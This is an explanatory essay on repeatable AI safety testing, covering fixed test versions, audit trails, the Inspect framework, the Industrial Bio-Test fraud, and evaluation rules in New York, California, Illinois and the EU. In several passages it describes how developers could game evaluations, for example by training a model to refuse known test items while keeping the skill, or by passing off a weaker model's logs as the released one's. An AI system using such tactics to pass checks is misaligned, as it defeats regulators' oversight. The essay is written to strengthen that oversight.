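# Repeatable AI safety tests as a basis for regulation: fixed versions, audit trails and the risk of checklist compliance

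## What a versioned test battery is and what it means to run it again

An AI safety test checks whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. One test might measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, and another how often it agrees to help with a weapon. The companies that build the models, government institutes and independent firms all run such tests. Many of the tests are automated. In these, software gives the model a list of tasks and scores the answers without a person judging each one. Consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in January 2026.

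A test battery is a set of tests that evaluators give to every model under the same rules, with a score for each test or one combined score. A versioned battery also carries a label, such as v1.0.0, which changes whenever someone alters the tests, so readers can trace any score to the exact tests that produced it.

### One test item from start to finish

A test item is one question or task within a test. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can hack might set it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, on a small Linux machine. To run the exercise, the evaluator needs an evaluation framework, which is software that presents items to a model, runs any tools, scores the answers and writes the records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes a free, open-source framework called *Inspect*, and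 its guide works through almost exactly this exercise.

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the items, each with an input (the text sent to the model) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). The solver produces an answer, and the scorer grades it. For the hacking exercise, the framework first starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the model's commands away from other machines, and copies the exercise files into it. Then it sends the model its instructions. The model can only produce text, so it replies with a command to run. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around the model, runs that command in the sandbox and sends back the output. The model uses the output to pick its next command, and this repeats until the model submits an answer. In the guide's version, the model gets three attempts and the exchange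 is limited to 30 messages.

The model passes this item if the flag appears in its answer. Free-text answers are harder to score. Another item in the guide asks how to store passwords for an authentication system, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. A model could phrase that correctly in many ways, so a second model, called the large language model (LLM) judge, compares the answer with the target and gives a verdict. Judges make mistakes, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends checking a sample of the verdicts against human ones. This guidance for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

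With the judge from the password example, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers unless the evaluator names a different grader. Two models tested with this default have different graders, so their scores are not cleanly comparable.

When the run ends, Inspect prints a summary of results and a link to the evaluation log. The log contains that run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, scoring decisions and configuration.

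### Fixing the settings and keeping the records

The limits of three attempts and 30 messages are part of the test, because the model would probably solve fewer exercises with one attempt and might well solve more with 300 messages. A configuration is every setting that can change a score, including the model version, the prompts, the scaffold, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words), the token budget (how much text the model may process) and the scoring rule. It also includes the hosting company, because hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns.

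Pinning means fixing a component to one specific version so that later runs use the same one. This step is easy to overlook. An early edition of the Inspect guide from the UK AI Security Institute contains an example that tests a model under the name "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest". That name is not pinned, because the model's developer can reassign "latest" to a newer model. Someone who ran the same command months later could have tested a different model.

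The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Its guidance allows prompts and other settings to differ between models if the aim is to learn the most that each can do, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. Anyone who compares two models' scores needs to know whether the evaluator used the same settings for both.

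An evaluation log covers one run, so even an accurate log can mislead. A developer might run a battery eleven times while adjusting the prompts and then report only the most convenient result. An outsider needs the audit trail, the retained chain of records that shows what the developer tested, how, when and with what result. NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* defines the term, for computer security, as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct a sequence of events from start to finish. In AI testing, the trail would include the ten unreported runs, with tags to separate debugging runs from the final one.

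### Four things that people call reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducible" and "replicable" inconsistently, sometimes with their meanings reversed. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some fields call a result "reproducible" when someone can recompute it from the original data and code, while others call this "replicable". The Association for Computing Machinery adopted the second usage in 2016 for the badges it attaches to articles. The National Academies committee chose "reproduce" for work with the original data and code, and "replicate" for studies that collect new data. For AI tests, it is also useful to have "rerun" for simply running the same test again, and "reconstruct" for working out from the records what happened.

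Suppose version 1.0.0 of a test battery consists of 100 capture-the-flag exercises. A developer runs it on a new model, reports that the model solved 12, give or take five, and concludes that the model is poor at hacking.

An auditor now obtains the exercises, the code and the configuration and runs all 100 exercises again. This counts as a rerun whatever the score. Completing it shows that the developer handed over a complete, working kit. If the run stops because a file is missing, nobody outside the company could have checked the score with that kit. A completed rerun is evidence about the reported score of 12 only once the auditor compares the two scores.

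Suppose the reported score on a hacking test is 12 and an auditor's rerun gives 14. That is within the stated margin, so the auditor has reproduced the result. A score of 31 would have fallen outside it, and the attempt would have failed. For computational work in general, the National Academies expect "near bitwise agreement" in many cases, meaning the same output almost digit for digit. Language models need a wider margin because their answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of the way hosts process requests in batches. Successful reproduction makes it much less likely that the 12 came from a mistyped figure, an undisclosed setting or a freak run. It doesn't establish that the score is a good measure of hacking ability. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target on which three arrows sit close together in the outer ring, so the shots are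 very consistent but far from the middle.

Replication means testing the same claim again with new items or a different method. If an outside evaluator writes 100 new exercises that seem about as difficult as the old ones, and the model solves 35, the original score of 12 is still reproducible, but the claim that the model is a poor hacker has failed to replicate. The new exercises may be easier, or the developer's training may have taught the model to refuse the old ones. Somebody has to investigate, because the replication alone can't show which explanation is right. The National Academies caution that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean that something was wrong with the original work. If the model had solved 13 of the new exercises, the developer's claim would be stronger than any rerun could make it, because it would no longer rest on one particular set of 100.

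Finally, suppose that the developer has withdrawn the model, so nobody can rerun the test. The auditor can still reconstruct the original run from its logs. In 30 of the 88 failed exercises, the auditor finds, the command tool crashed before the model had done anything, and the framework counted each crash as a failure. So the model solved 12 of the 70 exercises it attempted. A rerun might not have exposed this, because the same code could crash in the same places and produce the same score of 12. Errors of this kind are common enough that the EU's rulebook for the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires budgets for finding software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a model's measured capabilities.

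Reconstruction can't show what the model would have done in the 30 crashed exercises, and an auditor with incomplete or doctored logs will reconstruct the run incorrectly. Other fields have long required such records. US federal rules for laboratory studies (eCFR) define raw data to include worksheets, records and notes necessary for the "reconstruction and evaluation" of a study.

All four affect validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, but none of them establishes it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* accordingly lists reproducibility as one of three requirements for model evaluations, alongside internal validity and external validity. External validity concerns whether test results hold in the real world.

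### Who decides what on the strength of a score

The developer builds the model, usually tests it first, and decides whether to release it. Companies that have signed the EU Code must base that decision on their own finding about whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4 in the unofficial full text put online by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*). Test scores feed into that finding and also affect how much testing follows. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older reference model if, among other conditions, the new one scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Lower scores are favourable here because these benchmarks measure what the model can do. A "similarly safe" model does not need independent external evaluation under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, so a few points on a light-weight benchmark can help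 determine whether anyone outside the company examines the model.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests the model itself. It must judge whether a score reflects the model's real ability or only a weak attempt to elicit it, and then decide what to report. Under the Code, the developer must find qualified evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time, with 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods.

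An auditor, also independent, checks the developer's claims, records and procedures, sometimes without running any tests. The auditor determines whether the developer did what it reported and decides whether to vouch for the claim, while a third-party evaluator measures how well the model hacks. One firm could do both jobs, but the evaluator's work requires access to the model, and an auditor can do much of its work with only a good audit trail.

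The regulator decides whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice send a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before the model goes on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, demands for access to the model and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The regulator sees the reported numbers first and needs a way to check them.

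### The dispute over open and fixed tests

To rerun the 100 exercises, the auditor needs the same exercises, scoring rule and limits as in the original run. A developer with the same material knows what its next model will be tested on. If the exercises end up in the training data, the model may score higher than it would on unseen ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that training on a benchmark's format can have the same effect. Exercises can enter the training data without bad faith, because companies may collect public test items from the web along with other material. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer would prefer a low score and could train the model to refuse those particular exercises while leaving the skill in place.

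The obvious remedy is held-out items, which evaluators keep from developers so that nobody can prepare a model for them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 that NIST had begun a testing programme using such items, starting with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the items secret takes some effort, because testing a model on the developer's own servers sends every item to the developer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Outsiders who can't see the held-out items can't rerun them either, and have to trust whoever keeps them.

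Regulators who want a score that others can check have reason to ask for open tests that stay the same. The objection is that developers then know exactly what regulators will check, and can pass the tests without making their models any safer.

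## Why regulators and auditors want tests that outsiders can rerun

A developer that reports a score of 12 out of 100 on a hacking test usually has a stake in that number, because a low score can help it justify a release or avoid further testing. If nobody else can run the test, a regulator has to decide how far to trust the company. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that reproducibility is key to confidence in evaluations that trigger regulatory decisions. It also asks for portability, which means that outside organisations can run the same test on their own machines without much extra engineering.

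### Catching misreported scores

Suppose the model solved 31 exercises and the developer reported 12. A single rerun would probably expose this. The regulator doesn't have to rerun every test. If a developer misreports five results and the regulator reruns each reported result with a probability of 10%, the regulator has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching at least one, assuming that a rerun always exposes a false score. With 20 false results, the chance rises to about 88%. The developer can't tell which results the regulator will pick, so it has a reason to report all of them accurately.

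Selective reporting is harder to catch. Scores vary from run to run even with the same questions and prompt, and Paskov and colleagues cite noisy results across ten runs of one science test. A developer could run the hacking test ten times, get scores between 9 and 17, and report only the 9. An auditor who reruns the test five times and never gets a score below 12 has good reason to ask how many times the developer ran it.

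A rerun won't reveal that a developer tried ten prompts and reported only the lowest score, because an auditor who uses the same prompt will get the same low score. To find out, the auditor has to try other prompts or see the full audit trail. Reruns are therefore much better at exposing a lucky run than a convenient choice of settings.

### Comparing developers and defending decisions

A regulator might require extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20 of 100 hacking exercises. If developer A allows its model 30 messages per exercise and reports a score of 15, while developer B allows 300 and reports 28, only B has to add safeguards, although its model may be no better at hacking than A's. If the regulator can run both models with the same exercises, limits and scoring rule, it can hold both companies to the same standard. It would also need to choose each model's prompt by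 the same procedure, since giving both the same prompt can favour one of them.

Small developers may also benefit. Paskov and colleagues suggest that portable tests would ease the pressure towards industry concentration that regulatory costs create. A company with 20 employees can more easily run an existing test than design its own and persuade a regulator to accept it.

Suppose the regulator orders B to withdraw its model, and B says the score is wrong. With the exercises, code and configuration, B can run the test itself and point to a specific fault, such as a scorer that accepts a partial flag as a full solution. A court can also ask an independent expert to rerun it. Without those materials, the court has to choose between the regulator's word and the company's. The regulator also benefits, because if B's own rerun gives 28, B can no longer plausibly dispute the number. B then has to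 argue that 20 is the wrong limit or that the test measures hacking poorly, which are more useful arguments.

Being able to rerun a test matters more as the penalties grow. Paskov and colleagues note that in the EU, a poor result could plausibly lead to a fine or the removal of a model from the market. They accept that reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, and ask evaluators to justify its absence carefully. For example, a security expert might spend a week using conversation to get past a model's safeguards, and nobody could repeat that work exactly. A regulator could still act on the expert's findings, but they would probably be harder to defend if the developer challenged them.

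### Settling disagreements and sharing the work

Two competent testers can get very different scores from the same model. Suppose the developer gets 12, an outside evaluator gets 31, and their configurations differ in 16 settings. If the evaluator can run the developer's version of the test and also gets 12, the cause must be among those 16 settings. The evaluator can then switch eight of them to its own values and rerun the test. If the score jumps, the cause is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the other eight. When a single setting explains the gap, the evaluator can find it in four reruns by halving the remaining settings each time. The search takes longer when two settings matter only in combination, and random variation may force the evaluator to repeat some steps. If the testers can't run each other's tests, they can only compare descriptions of what they did, and those descriptions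 may omit the setting that matters.

Tests that outsiders can rerun also let organisations divide the work. One institute might employ biologists who can write good questions about pathogens, while another has people who know how to attack computer networks, and each can use the other's tests. According to Paskov and colleagues, EU law already provides for at least three kinds of tester: the developer, the AI Office and independent experts acting for the Office.

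Everyone who uses a shared test also inherits its faults. If the scorer rejects correct answers in an unusual format, five organisations could all arrive at the same wrong score. Their agreement would show that the software works the same way in five places, but it would add almost no evidence that the model is a poor hacker. To get that evidence, somebody has to replicate the finding, not just rerun the same test.

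### What happened at Industrial Bio-Test

Chemical regulation went through a crisis over unchecked test results half a century ago. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private company in Illinois, fed chemicals to animals and recorded which fell ill or died. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies and performed 35% to 40% of all tests in US private laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023). Rosner and Markowitz are historians who have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer. They write that US agencies had neither the resources nor the inclination to test the many new products themselves, so the agencies depended on the companies' integrity.

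In one study, IBT planned to feed the arthritis drug Naprosyn to rats for 24 months and test their blood and urine along the way. Philip Smith, the technician who had to write the report, searched the laboratory for the final blood and urine results and concluded that nobody had done the tests. He left those tables blank and refused to sign, but his copy of the finished report contained a full set of values, and somebody had written in his name. This account comes from Smith's grand jury testimony, as reported in The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983), an article that an environmental group published before the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug soon after it received the report.

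In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, began spot-checking recent test reports at random and picked the Naprosyn study. According to the report, none of the rats had developed cancer. Gross found this suspicious, because some rats in long studies always develop cancer naturally. He went to the laboratory to look at the raw data and found rats listed as dead in one part of the records and alive in another. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1983) later announced that a federal court had convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government.

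Published figures for the share of invalid studies differ. The EPA's 1983 summary of its review classed 594 (74%) of 801 studies on 140 pesticides as invalid, according to *IBT ↔ FRAWLEY OVERLAP*, an online research note that quotes the summary. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that all 801 were invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion piece, cites the transcript of a meeting at which the EPA accepted a figure of more than 80%. The 74% figure seems the most reliable because it comes with a count, but it doesn't measure proven fraud, since the EPA also treated a study as invalid, without reviewing it, if the manufacturer chose not to check it or agreed to replace it.

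An invalid study leaves the regulator without evidence that a pesticide is either safe or dangerous, and the EPA had already approved some of these products based on IBT's data. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the agency gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so. Many products had to go through what the EPA called "a lengthy retesting process".

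The scandal also produced new rules for laboratories, known as Good Laboratory Practice. The FDA's version took effect in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page on the history of the rules. The EPA issued matching standards in 1983 for tests of pesticides and toxic substances. The FDA rules, as reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* pages, cover how laboratories store, retrieve and retain records, and how the agency can disqualify a laboratory.

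These rules count worksheets and notes as raw data, so an inspector can pick one blood value from a report and ask for the worksheet behind it. IBT could not have produced a genuine worksheet for the final Naprosyn blood tests if, as Smith testified, nobody did them. A laboratory can now be faulted for missing records even if nobody can prove that it made up the numbers.

### How financial auditors check work

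Financial auditors have a similar rule about records, and they also repeat some of the work they check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, lists reperformance as a procedure auditors can use, which means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally carried out.

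For example, a clerk might have to match every invoice to an order and a delivery note before the company pays it. The auditor could ask the clerk whether this happens, or look for the clerk's initials on the invoices, but a clerk can initial an invoice without looking at it. If the auditor repeats the matching for 25 paid invoices and finds three that don't match, the control isn't working, even if the clerk initialed them all. The PCAOB's standard for audits of internal controls ranks tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce, with reperformance at the top, above inspecting documents, watching staff at work and asking them questions.

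An auditor's own work must also be open to inspection. AS 1215, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, requires records detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the original auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

This is a useful standard for AI tests because it assumes a skilled reader without inside knowledge. For AI tests, that reader would be an engineer who has run many evaluations but has never worked for the developer. If the documentation tells her to use "the usual prompt", she can't repeat the test or even understand the result without asking the developer. But AS 1215, like Good Laboratory Practice, is mainly a rule about records, and it doesn't require that anyone be able to perform the whole audit again.

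### A model can change between two tests

An AI model that an evaluator accesses remotely can change between two tests without the evaluator's knowledge, whereas ledger entries and stored chemical samples mostly stay the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a host may serve a degraded version of a model because of a software bug, a changed setting or quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power). Such changes are hard to spot from overall scores, so the Network advises evaluators to compare an early trial run with the developer's reported scores and investigate any large difference.

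Reruns are a weaker check on honesty when the model may have changed between tests. If a developer reports a score of 12 in March and an auditor gets 31 in June, the developer may have misreported the score, or the model may have changed. A dishonest developer can always claim that the model changed. The auditor can rule that out only if somebody has kept a copy of the March model and can show that it is identical.

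An evaluator has to establish which version of a model it tested, because a developer could supply a more cautious version than the one its customers get. Toxicologists have had a similar problem. After one IBT study of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, turned out less favourable than Monsanto had hoped, the company arranged for IBT to repeat some of the studies. Rosner and Markowitz report from internal documents that Monsanto sent new samples, which it described as cleaned up. A good result on a purer sample might reveal little about the product that people were already using.

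In another respect, AI tests are much easier to repeat than animal studies. Repeating a feeding study requires new animals and perhaps another two years. A stored model can attempt the same 100 exercises again from the same starting point, and an automated test may take only hours or days. A regulator could therefore realistically rerun AI tests routinely, whereas the EPA turned to repeat studies mostly after something had gone wrong.

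### Whether good records would be enough

Critics of reruns can point out that the FDA caught IBT by reading records. Gross noticed an implausible result in the Naprosyn study, asked for the raw data and found contradictions, all without repeating the study. The agency still works this way. According to MedTech Dive, it recently accused Mid-Link, a Chinese testing company, of copying or falsifying data after inspectors found several animals with exactly the same weight gain. The agency rejected all data from the company's studies. Records also remain useful after a developer has withdrawn a model. On this view, a regulator with complete logs has little need to rerun tests.

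The usual reply is that records can be false or incomplete, and IBT is an example. A Canadian regulator became suspicious of two mouse studies, one of an insecticide and one of a weedkiller, and asked for the raw data on deaths. According to The Amicus Journal, Smith testified that he spent at least 60% of his working time over the next four or five months inventing a consistent set of numbers. Canadian officials and the EPA both accepted the invented numbers. Investigators said IBT later shredded much of its data on other products, so the studies that produced that data can't be reconstructed.

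New tests are not the only way to expose forged records, and they can miss a forgery. When the manufacturer eventually repeated the two mouse studies, EPA toxicologists found the results satisfactory, and both products stayed on the market. An official who checked only whether the new studies also supported approval would have missed the forgery, because IBT's invented data had also supported approval. The repeat studies were valuable because they gave the EPA real evidence about the two products, which no inspection of IBT's files could have done.

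The case for reruns is stronger in AI, partly because convincing false records are easier to make. Smith needed months to invent his numbers, but a developer that wanted a low hacking score could run the test on a weaker model and label the logs with the stronger model's name. Every message, command and score in those logs would be genuine, so an auditor who looked for contradictions might find none. But if the auditor ran the same exercises on the model that customers use, and it solved 31 of them instead of the 12 shown in the logs, the developer would have to explain the difference.

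Rerunning tests and reviewing the results takes time and money, though. After fraud at Cetero, a company that tested drugs for manufacturers, the FDA asked for new studies. At one point it had finished reviewing only 21 of the 53 submissions, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. A regulator that tried to rerun every AI test could end up with a similar backlog. It would probably do better to require full records of every test and rerun a random sample, along with any test whose result looks implausible.

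## What laws and official guidance require

A regulator needs legal authority to obtain full records of every test and to rerun a sample of them. None of the AI laws in New York, California or Illinois gives it both powers. The European Union comes closer, because companies that sign its Code of Practice promise reproducible evaluations and the European Commission can test a model itself. Neither the state laws nor the EU rules specify a set of tests that every developer must run. A Chinese national standard goes further in that direction by setting the topics and minimum size of the question bank a company must use.

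A law that doesn't specify a set of tests can still require tests that others could repeat. It can also require less, such as retained records or just a description of what the developer did. An auditor who doubts a score can check it against full records, but a published summary may contain only an assurance that the model fell below the company's danger threshold.

### The replication clause in California and New York

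The strictest American wording on test records comes from a bill that never became law. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results behind that assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years.

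"Replicate" here refers only to the test procedure. A developer could have complied by recording enough for an outsider to rerun the test, without showing that the outsider would get a similar score. For the hacking test, sufficient detail would presumably have included the 100 exercises, the prompt, the tools, the message limit and the scoring rule. The bill didn't list any of these, and the duty to record applied only "as and when reasonably possible". A developer and a regulator could have disagreed about whether the record had to contain the exercises themselves or just a description of them.

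California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits starting in 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of the developer's duties, including the one on test records, and the developer would have had to provide unredacted materials as necessary. The bill didn't require the auditor to rerun any tests, but the auditor could have noticed if the records were too sparse for anyone to repeat them. Enforcement was weaker, because the bill reserved the main fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that kept poor records but had no accident would probably have faced a court order rather than a fine.

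Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, rather than for its rules on test records.

The clause then reappeared in New York, almost word for word. An early New York State Senate print of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined it with annual independent audits, as SB 1047 had done. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the clause but dropped the audits. Developers would have had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike in California, these penalties would have applied to poor records even if nobody was harmed.

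Without the audits, it was unclear who would read the records. The June text gave the attorney general access on request to the developer's safety and security protocol, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail. It gave no such access to the test records. The attorney general could presumably have obtained them in an investigation or a lawsuit, but an outside evaluator could not have done so. The clause mentioned "third parties" only to set the required level of detail and gave them no right to see the records.

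The records would still have been useful in court. The June text also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that prohibition, the attorney general would have needed evidence of how dangerous the model was, and the developer's own test results would have been an obvious source.

### What the 2026 amendment removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the agreed changes.

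The amendment removes the replication clause. It replaces the whole article that the RAISE Act had added to the state's business law, and the new article contains no specific duty to keep test records. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it won't require developers to keep enough detail for anyone to repeat a test.

Large frontier developers (those with annual revenues above $500 million) will instead have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum length for these summaries or require scores. A developer that had tested its model's hacking skills could probably comply by writing that the model solved fewer exercises than the company's threshold for concern.

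The new article sets only one retention period: developers must keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer that blacks out the hacking score in its report has to keep the score, but it can delete an evaluation log that was never part of the report. If a company ran the test eleven times and summarised one run, this law would not require it to keep records of the other ten.

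Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This rule should deter a company from inventing a score. But the attorney general would have to prove what the true score was, and the company may already have lawfully deleted the best evidence. The US rules for pesticide laboratories avoid this problem by making missing records a violation in itself.

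Stricter record-keeping could return under the new law in two ways. First, developers could commit to it themselves. Each large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A company whose framework promises to keep complete logs for ten years would break the law if it deleted them after two. It could weaken the promise first, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Second, the state could require it by regulation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which could extend to test details. If the office proposed a rule as demanding as the old clause, opponents would probably object that the legislature had only just removed that clause.

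Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit, since the old wording, "sufficient detail", left developers to guess how much was enough. The legislature could have fixed this by listing what the records must contain, but it chose to require less. The change does make compliance cheaper for companies that operate in several states, because they can prepare much the same documents for New York and California. Gluck (2026) found in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the amendments brought the two laws closer together but left some differences.

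### California's current law and the Illinois audits

In 2025 the California Legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as a replacement for SB 1047. The act has been in force since January 2026, and New York took most of the new text of its own law from it. The act likewise requires a published framework, summaries of risk assessments and five years' retention of redacted information, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require tests that outsiders can repeat.

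California's lawmakers chose to make developers disclose their safety practices rather than prescribe those practices. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of an earlier draft that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, but that the bill, unlike SB 1047, didn't require them to have that ability. Similarly, the final law requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but lets it choose the tests.

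Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may impose security and confidentiality protocols.

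The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor therefore works largely from what the developer has promised in its framework. If the developer has promised to test every new model for hacking skills before release, the auditor can ask for the logs and compare their dates with the release date. If it has promised five runs of each test, the auditor can count them. But if the framework doesn't mention repeated runs or fixed versions, the auditor has little basis for treating their absence as a breach.

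This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since an auditor could find them in breach of any precise promise. Customers, investors or regulators might press them to be more specific, and a company that already keeps good records risks little by promising to keep them. Still, the Illinois law would better support repeatable testing if it specified which test records a developer must have ready for the auditor. It is also unclear whether "materials" could include access to the model, which the auditor would need to rerun a test.

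There is no equivalent federal law. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would require testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation that month.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates testing more directly. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

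"Standardised" could mean that all developers should use the same protocols, which would make their scores comparable, or only that each company needs a fixed written protocol of its own. Article 55 doesn't settle this, and it names no protocol or tool. The requirement to reflect the state of the art weighs against the first reading, because a protocol that every company has used unchanged for three years is unlikely to be state of the art. The Commission could eventually supply common tests itself, since its 2024 decision setting up the AI Office tasked the office with developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models.

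Until a European harmonised standard appears, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the article and show the Commission that it does so in another adequate way. The Code thus has more practical weight than most voluntary documents, although the Commission can fine companies only for breaches of the Act.

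Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. The Code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate the results or improve on them. This goes further than the replication clause in New York's June 2025 text, which a developer could have satisfied with clear instructions. The Code also requires the results to agree when somebody follows the instructions, but it doesn't specify how closely. If the developer's score was 12, an outside score of 14 would surely count as consistent, but the Code gives no rule for deciding whether 18 would.

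The glossary lists several ways to show reproducibility, some much stronger than others. Successful reproduction by an independent third party is the most convincing, because someone else has run the test and obtained a similar result. Peer review also counts, but reviewers often read a description of the method without running anything. A developer may also securely release enough evaluation data, code and documentation for others to rerun the test, including details of the computing environment and of how it drew out the model's abilities. This doesn't show what result a rerun would produce. The last option is to use publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools. A company could run its hacking test in a public framework such as Inspect and cite this as evidence, even though a secret prompt or an unrecorded setting could prevent anyone from getting the same score.

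The Code doesn't require all of these together, so a developer has some freedom to choose the easiest. The AI Office could ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result. A test used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release seems worth having outsiders reproduce, while public tools and good documentation may be enough for a minor test.

### Samples, descriptions and the Commission's own tests

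Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the report that signatories give the AI Office on each model must also contain the relevant evaluation results and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The developer must supply a larger random sample if the AI Office later asks for one.

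Five samples would probably expose a common fault but miss a rare one. If the command tool crashed in 30 of the 100 hacking exercises, five exercises picked at random would include at least one crash about 84% of the time. If it crashed in only three, the chance falls to about 14%. The developer also picks the samples, and the AI Office can't easily tell whether they were picked at random. The Office could reduce this problem by choosing the exercise numbers when it requests more samples.

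Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This includes a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, which the AI Office can request. The period in New York's abandoned clause varied with the length of deployment, so it would have required eight years for a model deployed for three years and twelve years for one deployed for seven.

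New York's clause would also have required enough detail to repeat each test, while Measure 10.1 asks for a description and doesn't expressly mention complete evaluation logs. A developer that took this as permission to delete its logs would be taking a risk, because the AI Office may ask for further samples under Measure 7.3 and the developer couldn't provide them. Without the logs, an auditor reconstructing a run from six years ago may find a good account of the test but no record of what the model did. It would be simpler if the Code required signatories to keep the logs for the same ten years.

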